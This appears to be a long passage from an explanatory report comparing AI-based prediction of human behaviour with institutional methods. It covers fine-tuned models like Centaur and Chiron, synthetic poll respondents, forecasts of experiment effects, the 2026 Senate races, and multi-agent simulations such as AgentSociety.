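The alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. Researchers turn each record into text, such as the instructions for an experiment followed by one participant's choices, and have the model predict the next choice. The model gives each option a probability, and its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the option the person chose. The penalty is 1.6 if p is 0.2 and 0.5 if p is 0.6. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over a very large number of choices. The fine-tuned model can then read the record of someone who wasn't in the training data and predict what that person will do next.

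The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which the cognitive scientist Marcel Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and ten million choices. The experiments include memory tests and games where players must work out which of several gambles pays best. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama and specialised psychological models did, even in some tasks it was not trained on.

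*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on tasks much less like its training data. It used nine studies in which programmers read computer code and, for instance, worked out what a program would print or rated how readable it was. Centaur predicted the spread of their answers more accurately than Llama did. The researchers then removed parts of the prompt to see what each model relied on. Centaur gained more than Llama from the description of the task and less from seeing earlier answers, so it wasn't simply copying habits such as a preference for high ratings.

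Psychologists disagree about whether such a model reveals anything about how people think or only fits the data. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), Shah, Warstadt and colleagues argue that matching people's behaviour is not enough to explain their thinking. A model can reach the same answers as people by a completely different process, as a pocket calculator does with sums. It can also match people well on average but fail in the few conditions designed to distinguish between theories. Before treating a model as an explanation, they would want an explicit account of how its outputs correspond to human thinking, and comparisons between models that show which features produce the match. They count Centaur's breadth in its favour, because a coincidental match is less likely across many tasks than in one. Lehmen and colleagues' comparison with Llama is the kind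 of evidence Shah and colleagues ask for, but it shows only that training on behaviour helps, not what the model has learned.

An institution doesn't need an explanation as long as the predictions are accurate, but Centaur's record on prediction is mixed. When Peng and colleagues used it in place of GPT-4.1 as the basis for their twins, it performed worse. They mention the older Llama model it is built on and the format of their prompts as possible reasons. Predicting someone's next move in a laboratory game from their previous moves may also be a different skill from predicting their opinions.

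### Chiron

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Chiron, a model trained on a much wider range of material. The Peking University team fine-tuned an open Chinese model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on just four Nvidia A100 chips. The training and test data consist of 288,307 records of people, 1.4 million answers or choices, and about 100,000 scores on 109 psychological traits. Most of the records are questionnaires. Others are essays, tweets and Reddit posts, and 56 come from myPersonality, the Facebook project behind the 2013 study. The team filled gaps with artificial material, including thousands of short first-person stories that a language model wrote to illustrate particular traits.

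Chiron learns three tasks at once: measuring traits, predicting individual answers and simulating populations. In the measurement task, it reads someone's records and has to reproduce their scores for traits such as anxiety or conscientiousness. A chatbot would write the score as text, which tends to produce flattering and rather similar scores for everyone. Chiron instead calculates it from h, the list of numbers that represents what the model has read about the person:

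score = a × cos(h − μ, v) + b

Here μ is the average of h over many people, and v is a direction the model learns for each trait. The cosine is large when the person differs from the average in that direction, and a and b set the scale. The penalty is the squared difference between the predicted score and the real one.

In the prediction task, Chiron sees some of a person's questionnaire answers and predicts others. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability Chiron gave to the person's actual answer. Ye and colleagues also use ordinary blogs, which come without a questionnaire. A language model extracts statements about the blogger's habits and preferences, and the team hides a quarter of them. Chiron then tries to pick each hidden statement from four options.

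The population task trains Chiron to produce a realistic spread of answers to an experiment. Researchers rarely publish each participant's answers, so the team created virtual participants whose answers match the published averages, spread and differences between groups. The total penalty is a weighted sum of the penalties from the three tasks, with a weight of 8 on measurement and 1 on each of the others.

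Ye and colleagues tested individual prediction on 4,767 cases in 29 domains, mostly personality and attitude questionnaires. Chiron's average accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for three leading general models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). It came first in 28 of the 29 domains. These figures look low beside the 72% for Twin-2K-500 because they count only exact matches, while the Twin-2K-500 figure includes credit for near misses.

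Much of the advantage comes from familiarity with the questionnaires. In the 25 domains included in its prediction training, Chiron scored 0.522 on new people, and the best general model scored 0.425. In the four domains left out, its lead shrank from ten percentage points to two (0.391 against 0.370). Even there, Chiron had an advantage on three of the four questionnaires, because it had learned to measure traits from them. On the fourth, a personality survey absent from all its training, Chiron scored 0.343 and Claude 0.340, well within the margin of error. Chiron's lead was also small on the World Values Survey, which covers the moral and political attitudes that interest governments (0.713 against 0.698).

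The comparison may also make Chiron look somewhat better than it is, because the general models ran with their reasoning switched off. Ye and colleagues compared Chiron only with other language models, not with a method that always gives the most common answer, so the result doesn't show how much of the 0.504 reflects knowledge of the individual.

Chiron's trait scores are slightly more accurate than those of the general models. Across five collections of personal writing, their average correlation with the writers' own self-reports was 0.390, compared with 0.320 to 0.353 for the three leading general models. Chiron therefore accounts for about 15% of the differences between people, and the best of the others for about 12%. Its highest correlation, 0.64, was for anxiety in people who had written about their worries during the pandemic, so the texts dealt with anxiety directly. For agreeableness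 in Reddit users, its correlation was 0.25, and all three general models did better.

The population results show a much larger improvement. Ye and colleagues simulated 15 experiments that Chiron had not seen, and measured effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of answers within them. The general models' simulated people were too similar to one another, which made the effects look far too large. These models had average errors between 1.25 and 3.90, while Chiron's was 0.224. Chiron also got the direction of the effect right in 90.5% of comparisons, compared with 79% to 83% for the general models, and was much better at recognising experiments that had found no effect. However, it detected only 20 of the real effects, while the other models detected 29 to 31.

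An error of 0.224 is still large for people who design messages. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, and the effects of the CVS vaccination reminders were much smaller. Chiron might help a researcher decide which experiments to run, but it couldn't have predicted how many more CVS patients would get vaccinated because of a text message.

### What an institution could do with the same records

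The gradient-boosted trees in Park and colleagues' study are a close substitute for the models institutions already use to predict one person from the records of many similar people. This standard technique combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. The trees predicted 72.6% of answers from demographics and survey answers alone. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted 69.3% from survey answers, and 72.8% when it also had the interviews.

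The trees had an advantage in the contest because they had learned from other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. They also seem to have had more of each person's answers to work with. But an institution would often have the same advantage. Where it has asked a question or recorded an outcome many times, these results give little reason to think that a prompted language model would beat the methods it already uses. Language models are more useful where no past outcomes exist. A retailer considering a product that nobody has sold yet can't train a conventional model on previous buyers, but it can ask the twins about it.

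Institutions can also combine the two approaches by fine-tuning a language model on their own records. In Park and colleagues' study, fine-tuning produced the best result, 75.2%, with a much smaller model than Claude. Some of the fine-tuned model's lead over the trees may come from the interviews, which the trees didn't use. If so, companies with large stores of emails, complaints and call transcripts could benefit, since conventional models make little use of them. *Synthetic Personalities* builds twins without special interviews, from existing surveys of people's work, family, possessions and use of time, which are closer to everyday business data.

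A direct test would give a company's own model and a language model the same customer records, then score both on predicting something the customers did later, such as missing a payment. None of these teams ran such a test. They mostly predicted what people say in questionnaires. Real behaviour may be harder to predict, as major life outcomes have been for every method. When Park and colleagues' participants played for money, none of the prompted twins predicted their choices clearly better than the average choice did. Fine-tuning on interviews and surveys reduced the error from 0.28 to 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer, and fine-tuning on demographics alone reduced it to 0.25.

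Ye and colleagues have published Chiron's code, model and data, so any company could now compare Chiron with its current methods on its own customers. They write that nobody should use Chiron for covert surveillance or for high-stakes automated decisions about hiring, credit or insurance. Lenders and insurers, however, are among the institutions best placed to make the comparison, because they have some of the best records of what people later did.

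## How AI predicts polls, elections and experiments

A lender has to predict what individual customers will do, but a campaign or a ministry can often work with predictions about a group, such as how many people support a measure, who will win a seat, or which of two letters brings in more payments. Errors about individuals can cancel out, so a model that is mediocre at predicting one person may still answer these questions well. Institutions already have strong methods for answering them in polls and randomised trials, and researchers have now compared AI with both.

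### How synthetic respondents work

To simulate a poll, researchers first need a list of people for the model to imitate. Some take it from a real survey. For *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) took the characteristics of respondents to the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, and told ChatGPT 3.5 to answer as each of them. Others draw the list from a table that divides the population into cells, such as women in Ohio aged 30 to 44 with a degree, and gives the number of people in each.

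The researchers turn each set of characteristics into a short description, called a persona, and put it in the prompt with the survey question. They can record either a single answer or the probability the model gives each option. If the model gives a persona a 62% chance of voting Democratic, that persona adds 0.62 of a vote to the Democratic total.

For an experiment, the personas answer once after reading the message and once after reading an unrelated text, and the predicted treatment effect is the difference between the two averages. Experiments are easier to predict than polls in one respect, because errors that are the same in both conditions cancel out. If the model overstates support for a carbon tax by ten points in both, the predicted effect doesn't change. A synthetic sample can therefore give a good estimate of how a message would change public opinion even when its estimate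 of that opinion is bad.

### Predicting experiments

In a study published in *Nature* in July 2026, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All 70 were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. GPT-4 simulated the participants, and its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier version of the paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects, which accounts for about 72% of the variation between effects (0.85²).

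GPT-4's training data might have included reports of the experiments, so Ashokkumar and colleagues separately analysed studies that had not been published or posted online before that data ended. The correlation remained high. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, mentions a newer test of the same kind, in which the economist Eva Vivalt had language models predict randomised trials registered with the American Economic Association and published in 2026. The models did so with "surprising accuracy". Prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run in private, also did well in the *Nature* study, so an institution could use the method without sharing its plans with an AI company.

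GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. Pooled forecasts are harder to match than the guesses of individual political practitioners, which barely beat chance. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) studied human forecasts for 100 research projects and found that the average forecast predicted the real effect quite well. Expertise in the relevant field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. An institution could pool human forecasts in this way, but it would have to recruit forecasters for every question.

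The *Nature* study also covered 15 megastudies with 606 effects. GPT-4's correlations were lower there, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. Megastudies are closer to what institutions do, but they are harder to predict because the effects within a single trial vary less. Suppose a model's predictions equal the true effects plus random errors with a standard deviation of two points. Across experiments on very different subjects, true effects might have a standard deviation of four points, and the correlation would be 4/√(4² + 2²), or 0.89. If the effects within a single trial have a standard deviation of only half a point, the correlation falls to 0.5/√(0.5² + 2²), or 0.24. A correlation of 0.85 across 70 experiments is therefore weak evidence that a model can find the best of eight text messages.

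Even a modest correlation between predicted and actual effects can help an institution choose what to test. Advertisements in the 2020 presidential race had an average effect of 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A campaign that tests ten similar advertisements at random and keeps the best can expect an effect of about 1.26 points. If it instead writes 1,000, uses a model with a correlation of 0.4 to pick the ten most promising, and tests only those, it can expect about 1.55 points from the best one. Both figures assume that effects are normally distributed and that the trials are large enough to identify the winner. The model increases the expected effect by about a quarter for very little money, but the campaign still needs to run the trial.

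### The right order and the wrong size

A model that doubles effect sizes, as GPT-4 did, can mislead an institution that has to cover its costs. Suppose a charity has three versions of an appeal, which would raise the share of people who donate by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 percentage points. A version has to add 1.2 points to cover its costs. The model predicts 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 points. This puts the versions in the right order, so the charity can safely choose the third. But the model also predicts that the second version would make money, when it would actually lose money.

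Researchers who use a model to plan a trial may recruit too few people if the model overestimates the effect. A trial needs about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but only about 100 per group for an effect of 0.4. If the model predicts 0.4 and the true effect is 0.2, a trial with 100 people per group has only about a 29% chance of detecting it.

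Halving the predictions would help, but the right number to divide by may differ between survey experiments and text messages from a pharmacy, and only real trials can determine it. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that human forecasters also overestimate effects. A model trained on a literature full of exaggerated results has probably learned some of that exaggeration. Simulated people also read every message in full, which voters rarely do.

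*Automated Social Science*, as summarised by The Living Library, describes a system that proposes hypotheses about social situations and tests them on simulated people. Here too, when the researchers asked the model directly what the simulations would show, it predicted the direction of the effects well but not their size. In a simulated auction, the bidders' behaviour closely matched economic theory, but the model's direct predictions of the final prices were inaccurate. Running the simulation therefore produced information that the model could not provide when asked directly.

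Models are even worse at predicting interactions, where an effect depends on something else, for instance when a message works on older people but not on younger ones. According to *The AI interviewer*, a research team used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Matching messages to audiences relies on such interactions. Detailed data on each person don't guarantee accurate predictions either. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the digital twins in Twin-2K-500 reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in humans.

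### Field experiments and SocSci210

Field experiments, unlike survey experiments, record what people do in ordinary life, such as paying a bill or turning up for work. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built an automated system that uses a language model to predict the outcomes of field experiments, and applied it to 276 of them. *The AI interviewer* reports that it was about 78% accurate. *Simulating Public Opinion* adds that its performance was very uneven, and was worse for studies on gender and for studies in non-Western settings.

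This is encouraging for AI, because institutions are interested in field experiments, but the 78% figure is hard to interpret. Journals prefer trials that found an effect, so a forecaster who always predicts that the intervention worked would also be right much of the time. Published experiments may also have been in the training data. The trials that Vivalt used are a better test on both counts, since their results came out in 2026 and registration makes it easier to spot failed trials that went unreported.

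Fine-tuning on the answers of people in earlier experiments, as with Centaur, can also improve these predictions. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, introduced SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The paper's strongest model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen with 14 billion parameters, predicted the spread of answers in completely new studies 36% better than the same model without fine-tuning. Another version of the paper puts the improvement at 26%. Both figures are relative, so if the original model's predicted shares were ten percentage points off, a 36% improvement would still leave them 6.4 points off.

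Fine-tuning on individual answers works because of how the penalty treats disagreement. If 30% of people choose an option and the model gives it probability p, the average penalty is:

−0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p is 0.3. The model therefore does best by learning how often people give each answer, including unpopular ones. The same principle helps explain why Chiron predicted effect sizes so much better than general models.

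### Opinion polls

Polls are a harder test for synthetic respondents, because errors in the level of support no longer cancel out. Verasight, an American company that sells surveys of real people, has published a series of reports on synthetic respondents. It has a commercial interest in the result, but it publishes its method. Verasight's *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compared 1,500 real respondents with 1,500 synthetic ones. The average error ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. A random sample of 1,500 people would miss by about one point on average through chance alone.

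Models with greater general ability did not reliably do better. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, did best of the five OpenAI models that Verasight first tried. The newer and far more capable o3 and GPT-5 both did worse, as Verasight notes in its full report. An institution cannot assume that the next model will simulate the public better just because it is better at mathematics.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the error for Donald Trump's approval rating was about four points, but results were much worse on less polarised and newer questions. A model's training data includes many reports of Trump's approval rating and of how closely it follows party, so the model is partly repeating what pollsters have already found. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, synthetic respondents asked about local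 rules on house building preferred the option that most real people rejected, and hardly any of them answered "don't know".

The same report found larger errors for smaller groups. Estimates for Black and Hispanic respondents were off by roughly 15 points on average, and estimates for some small subgroups were off by as much as 30. About 20% of the real people who disapproved of Trump had synthetic counterparts who approved of him. A campaign that already knows the national figure would learn very little from such data about where it is weak.

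The Pew Research Center, a non-profit that runs its own panel of randomly recruited Americans, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, and that errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

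Some evidence is more favourable to AI. *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study whose leaders work at New York University and the London School of Economics. They compared a synthetic platform with seven online sampling services, using answers from 7,755 people in Britain. The synthetic results closely matched the human ones. The services included opt-in panels, where anyone can sign up to answer surveys for money. Matching these panels is useful to the many companies that buy their data, but it is easier than matching the population.

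Opt-in panels are also getting worse, partly because of AI. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) describes fake respondents, some run by AI bot farms, that are becoming harder to detect and particularly distort estimates for young and Hispanic adults. The Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five automated accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day for a dollar apiece, could collect $30,000 a month. High-quality polls keep out such fraud by choosing whom to invite, but they have rapidly become more expensive and pollsters now conduct fewer of them. AI could therefore become more accurate than the polls most institutions can afford, even if AI itself doesn't improve.

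Synthetic survey results can be consistent without being accurate. Steffen Jahn and colleagues ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three successive weeks, with human samples and 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. According to the blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), the synthetic samples in *Consistently Wrong* could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without matching people's results equally well. A client who checks a synthetic survey by running it again may therefore become more confident in a wrong answer.

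### Variance collapse

Many of these errors have a common source. People's answers vary partly because groups differ from one another and partly because people within each group differ:

total variance = variance between groups + average variance within groups

Suppose demographics account for 5% of the variance in answers to a question, and a model gives every persona the average answer of its demographic group. The simulated answers then have only 5% of the real variance and a standard deviation 22% of the real one (√0.05). This loss of variance is called variance collapse. Recht describes it as a lack of diversity within the made-up categories, so that, for example, every forty-something computer science professor with a blog gives the same answers.

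Collapse within groups can make the differences between groups look larger. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women support a policy, and the model picks the most likely answer for each persona. Every simulated man then supports the policy and every simulated woman opposes it. With equal numbers of men and women, overall support is still 50%, the true figure, but the gap between men and women grows from 20 points to 100. Pew's twins showed both exaggerated group differences and nearly universal answers. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) warn that a correct overall figure can hide such mistakes. They note that Bisbee and colleagues found accurate overall results but wrong links between people's characteristics and their opinions, and that later researchers have still tended to cite the study as a success for language models.

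The way developers train chatbots probably makes the problem worse. A model that has only learned to predict text should give an unpopular opinion roughly as often as it appears in similar texts. Developers then train the model to produce answers that human raters, or another model acting as a rater, score highly. In the standard version of this method, which includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, the ideal result for two possible answers A and B is:

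new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(r/β)

Here r is the difference between the two answers' scores, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model gives A a probability of 60%, its odds are 1.5. With r/β equal to 2, the new odds are 1.5 × 7.4, or about 11, so the probability of A rises to 92% even though nobody's opinion has changed.

Raters also tend to like answers that are informed, polite and reasonable, while real respondents' answers are often none of these. Training on raters' preferences would fit the shortage of "don't know" answers in Verasight's data and the fact that nearly all the twins knew how many African countries are in the United Nations. This explanation is still an inference from how the training works. The cleanest test would give the same personas to an open model before and after this training and compare the spread of each version's answers with the spread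 among real people.

### The 2026 Senate races

Elections allow a fairer comparison because the result isn't known when the forecasts are made, and the vote count later shows which forecast was right. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested synthetic respondents on 14 competitive races. For each state, Morris and two colleagues drew 1,000 personas from a table with 21 million cells. They adjusted the table to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on how many Americans identify with each party. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each side. The team froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

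The measure was the root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties. It squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count for more. For example, misses of 2 and 10 points average 6 points, but their root-mean-square error is 7.2.

| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
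| Average error towards the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The polls were more accurate, but neither method did very well. Most of the difference between them came from an error shared by all the races. The mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the square of the spread around it, so removing the average error leaves √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the synthetic respondents and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or 5.1 points, for the polls. The model was almost as good as the polls at predicting how states differed, but worse at judging the national mood. Because a national shift affects every race at once, 14 races in one year provide much less evidence than 14 independent tests would, and another election could reverse a result this close.

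Both methods leaned towards the Republicans. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) confirms that polls in general got the direction of the election right but understated the Democrats' advantage. Dimock had warned before the vote that surveys measure preferences fairly well but are poor at predicting turnout, because people are bad at forecasting their own behaviour. The synthetic respondents had the same weakness. Their errors were largest for people who had not voted in 2024, young people, and independents who leaned to neither party. Party loyalty and past votes are least useful for predicting how these groups will behave.

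The simulation got the direction of most demographic divides right (the correlation with CNN's voter poll was 0.79) but made them too small, whereas Pew found that simulated divides were too large. The use of probabilities may explain the difference, because uncertain predictions for every persona bring the group averages closer together, while making the model pick one answer per persona widens the gaps.

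The synthetic forecast also depended partly on polling, because it took one of its most important inputs, the balance between the parties, from Pew's surveys of real people. As polling stands now, an institution that replaced all its surveys with personas would soon have no recent data to calibrate them with.

### Measurement or forecast

Recht, a computer scientist who teaches a course on forecasting, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A forecast predicts something that has not happened yet, such as the number of ballots a candidate will receive. A measurement has to correspond to something that already exists, and it is much less clear what "the percentage of likely voters who would vote for candidate X today" corresponds to.

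Recht sees nothing wrong with replacing a poll's respondents with a model if the poll is a forecast. Many experts think economic growth, the president's approval rating and incumbency predict most elections. Pollsters also use models to correct for people who don't answer, and Recht suspects pollsters could often predict the winner without the poll. He considers language models excellent at prediction, and the experiments support this view more clearly than the Senate races do.

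Unlike an election forecast, an estimate of how many people support looser building rules can't be checked against a later event. When Pew's human and synthetic samples disagreed, Recht asked which was right, and whether anyone should trust the online panel. Surveying real people still has advantages: the sources of error are known, other surveys can check the results, and people can give answers that no existing text would have suggested. A synthetic sample can reflect a change of mind only after somebody has described it in the model's training text or prompt.

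The distinction affects which results count when comparing AI with institutions. A party that wants to win a seat needs a forecast, and it can use any method with a better record. A government that wants to know whether people accept a new tax needs a measurement, and it would have to run a real survey to check whether its synthetic one was accurate.

### Where AI leads, ties and trails

| Task | Compared with | Result for AI |
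|---|---|---|
| Cost and speed of a first estimate | Surveys and trials | Leads |
| Judging which message will persuade | Individual practitioners | Probably leads, but on different sets of messages |
| Effects in survey experiments | Pooled human forecasts | Ties |
| Effects in megastudies | Pooled expert forecasts | Ties, at a lower level of accuracy |
| Answers of British online respondents | Commercial sampling services | Close to a tie, for one platform |
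| Exact size of an effect | A randomised trial | Trails, with effects about twice too large |
| Margins in 14 Senate races | Polling averages | Trails, by 8.3 points to 6.4 |
| Opinion on new questions | Surveys of real people | Trails |
| Opinion in small subgroups | Surveys of real people | Trails badly |

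## What many agents add to one model

The synthetic polls of the 2026 Senate races used 1,000 personas per state, but one model answered for all of them, and the personas didn't interact. People who expect AI to overtake institutions often imagine a more ambitious system of thousands of agents that remember earlier events, talk to one another and run continuously. An operator could use such a swarm to simulate a population, do research on real people, or influence them. In each case, the benefit over a single model depends on whether the extra agents add information the model doesn't already have.

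### Why more copies soon stop helping

Suppose N copies of a model estimate support for a policy, each from the point of view of a different simulated person, and the operator averages their answers. The error of each copy has three parts:

error = b + √r · s · U + √(1 − r) · s · e

Here b is a fixed bias shared by all copies, U is a random error shared by all copies on a given question, and e is a random error specific to one copy. Both U and e have mean zero and variance one. The spread of the random errors is s, and r is the correlation between the random errors of any two copies. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses the same split between shared and individual errors to describe groups of different language models.

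Averaging shrinks only the individual part, so the expected squared error of the average is:

b² + r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/N

If copies of a model have a bias of 6 points, a spread of 10 points and a correlation of 0.1, the root-mean-square error is 11.7 points for one copy, 7.4 for ten, 6.80 for 500 and 6.78 for 5,000. Even an infinite number of copies would leave an error of 6.78 points.

Verasight found a similar pattern when it built the strongest synthetic poll it could. It drew agents from American census records, used about 15,000 real interviews to estimate each agent's party, ideology and past vote, and had GPT-5.4 give the probability of each answer to 16 questions. Going from 500 to 5,000 agents reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, for about ten times the cost. (This is an average absolute error, while the formula gives a root-mean-square error, so the useful comparison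 is how little both figures change.)

The poll missed Donald Trump's approval rating by 2.1 points, but it missed how much people had heard about an American strike in Venezuela by 12.8 points. The strike happened after the model was trained, and adding more agents can't help when none of them has the news. Putting current news into the prompts made most answers worse, because the agents treated the national figures in the briefing as instructions and started to answer alike.

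When Verasight combined GPT and Claude, two models from different companies, the error stayed about the same. Tests on other subjects help explain why. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme cases. If the models' biases had been independent, averaging all 15 would have made the bias almost four times smaller. In three of four tests, it barely shrank.

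Voting has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

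A large synthetic sample can also look far more reliable than it is. The usual margin of error for 5,000 respondents is about 1.4 points, but Verasight's average error was nearly five times as large. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) proposes limiting the number of simulated answers so that the margin of error covers the true result as often as it should. That limit is roughly the number of human respondents the model can replace.

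That number can be small. When opinion is evenly split, one randomly chosen person's answer to a yes-or-no question has a standard deviation of 50 points. Real people don't share a model's errors, so the average of 55 such answers has an error of 50/√55, or 6.7 points. In the example above, 55 random people would do slightly better than any number of agents.

### Simulated societies

The formula doesn't cover agents that affect one another. An epidemic or a bank run depends on who meets whom, so even perfect predictions of how each person acts alone wouldn't be enough to forecast it. A simulation with interacting agents could therefore reveal something that no single answer from the model contains.

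*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan et al., 2025) describes one of the most detailed attempts. Each agent has a profile, including age, education and personality, and a changing record of its mood, money and needs. It remembers events and its thoughts about them. It also has family, friends and colleagues, with a score from 0 to 100 for how close it is to each. When food becomes an agent's most urgent need, the language model plans a meal, a formula chooses a place based on distance and attractiveness, and the visit is added to the agent's memory. An agent that needs company might write to a close friend, whose reply can change its mood or opinions.

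The largest simulations had 10,000 agents, each with about 490 interactions a day. About 466 of those were requests for data about the simulated city, and only nine were messages to other agents.

Piao and colleagues used the system for five social experiments and compared two of them with real outcomes. In one, they gave every agent $1,000 a month. Consumption rose and depression fell, as in a real trial in Texas. The comparison covers only the direction of these effects, which most people could have guessed. The other experiment simulated 1,000 residents of Columbia, South Carolina, during Hurricane Dorian in 2019. Simulated and real trips both fell as the storm approached and recovered afterwards, although the size and speed of the changes differed somewhat. The agents received weather updates and the researchers rescaled both curves, so the match shows that the agents stayed at home at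 roughly the right time, but not that they made the right number of trips.

The other three experiments, on polarisation, inflammatory messages and low-carbon travel, had no measured real-world outcome to match. In the polarisation experiment, agents discussed gun control, and one group received only messages that opposed its views. Every agent in that group shifted, with 89% becoming more moderate and 11% changing sides. Real campaign advertisements shift voting intentions by about one or two points. An institution that relied on this simulation would greatly overestimate its power to persuade.

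*Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) describes how researchers at MIT simulate millions of people with fewer queries to a language model. They sort people into types by characteristics such as age and income, and ask the model several times what someone of each type would do. If the model answers "stay at home" in two out of three attempts, each person of that type has a two-thirds chance of staying at home. People of the same type can therefore act differently, even though the simulation doesn't query the model about each person. With 100 types, two decisions and three attempts at each, the simulation needs 600 queries, whether the city has a thousand residents or ten million.

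In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested the method on New York City during the pandemic. With about 400 queries, they simulated 8.4 million people's weekly decisions about whether to work. The results correlated positively with official labour data in three of the city's five boroughs. They then compared three simulations that forecast unemployment and infections. The two that used a language model each had a budget of 300 queries per step.

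| Simulation | Mean squared error, unemployment | Mean squared error, infections |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million people, with model answers for each type | 24.6 | 95 |
| 8.4 million people following fixed rules | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| 300 people, with model answers for each person | 57.0 | 4,312 |

This is the best evidence here that a large simulated population helps, because the best version made no more queries to the model than the version with 300 people. The improvement came from combining the model's answers with a full-sized network of homes, workplaces and journeys. The fixed rules also beat the 300 individual agents, so on this task the size of the population mattered more than how cleverly each simulated person behaved.

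*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) finds that sharing answers within a type works when everyone reacts to the same information, such as citywide case numbers. It doesn't work for infection, which depends on local contacts. A model in which everyone mixes evenly predicts too high a peak, because people who know each other tend to have friends in common, and a virus in such a group soon runs out of new people to infect.

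Chopra and colleagues don't show that their method forecasts better than an institution would. They compared their three simulations only with one another, not with a health department's forecasts or a simple rule such as assuming no change. They also tuned all three to real infection and unemployment figures, which institutions had collected. The study covers one city in one unusual period, and the researchers acknowledge that the language model may have learned about later events in training.

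*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) has the most simulated people, but they don't interact. The researchers created 8.3 billion personas, about one for every person on Earth, using a list of 1,290 characteristics. The personas can answer surveys or try out chatbots, websites and apps. The researchers ran 18,189 trials, so almost none of the personas have been used. One agent can't influence another because the trials share no information. The personas are also not a representative sample of humanity. Nearly a third of the million released come from Wikipedia biographies.

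Li and colleagues report that agents behaved as their profiles required in 91.5% of 400 trials. An agent described as cautious passes by acting cautiously, whether or not a real cautious person would have done the same. In a test of a meal-planning chatbot, none of 82 characteristics had a statistically significant link to whether agents expected to follow the plan, after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They recommend MatrAIx for finding problems before a product's release, and consider human studies necessary before anyone applies the results to real populations.

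Even realistic agents may not add up to a realistic society. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that researchers often confuse the two, and cites a review in which 22 of 35 studies judged their simulations mainly by whether they seemed believable. Repeated interaction can also turn small errors into large ones. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) warns that arbitrary choices of prompt, profile or model may greatly change the outcome. Huxiu describes an experiment by the company Emergence AI with five worlds of ten agents each, four running on different models and the fifth on a mixture. Some fell into chaos or collapsed for lack of cooperation, while others developed a fairly stable government. A forecast of a human society based on these worlds would therefore have depended on the model.

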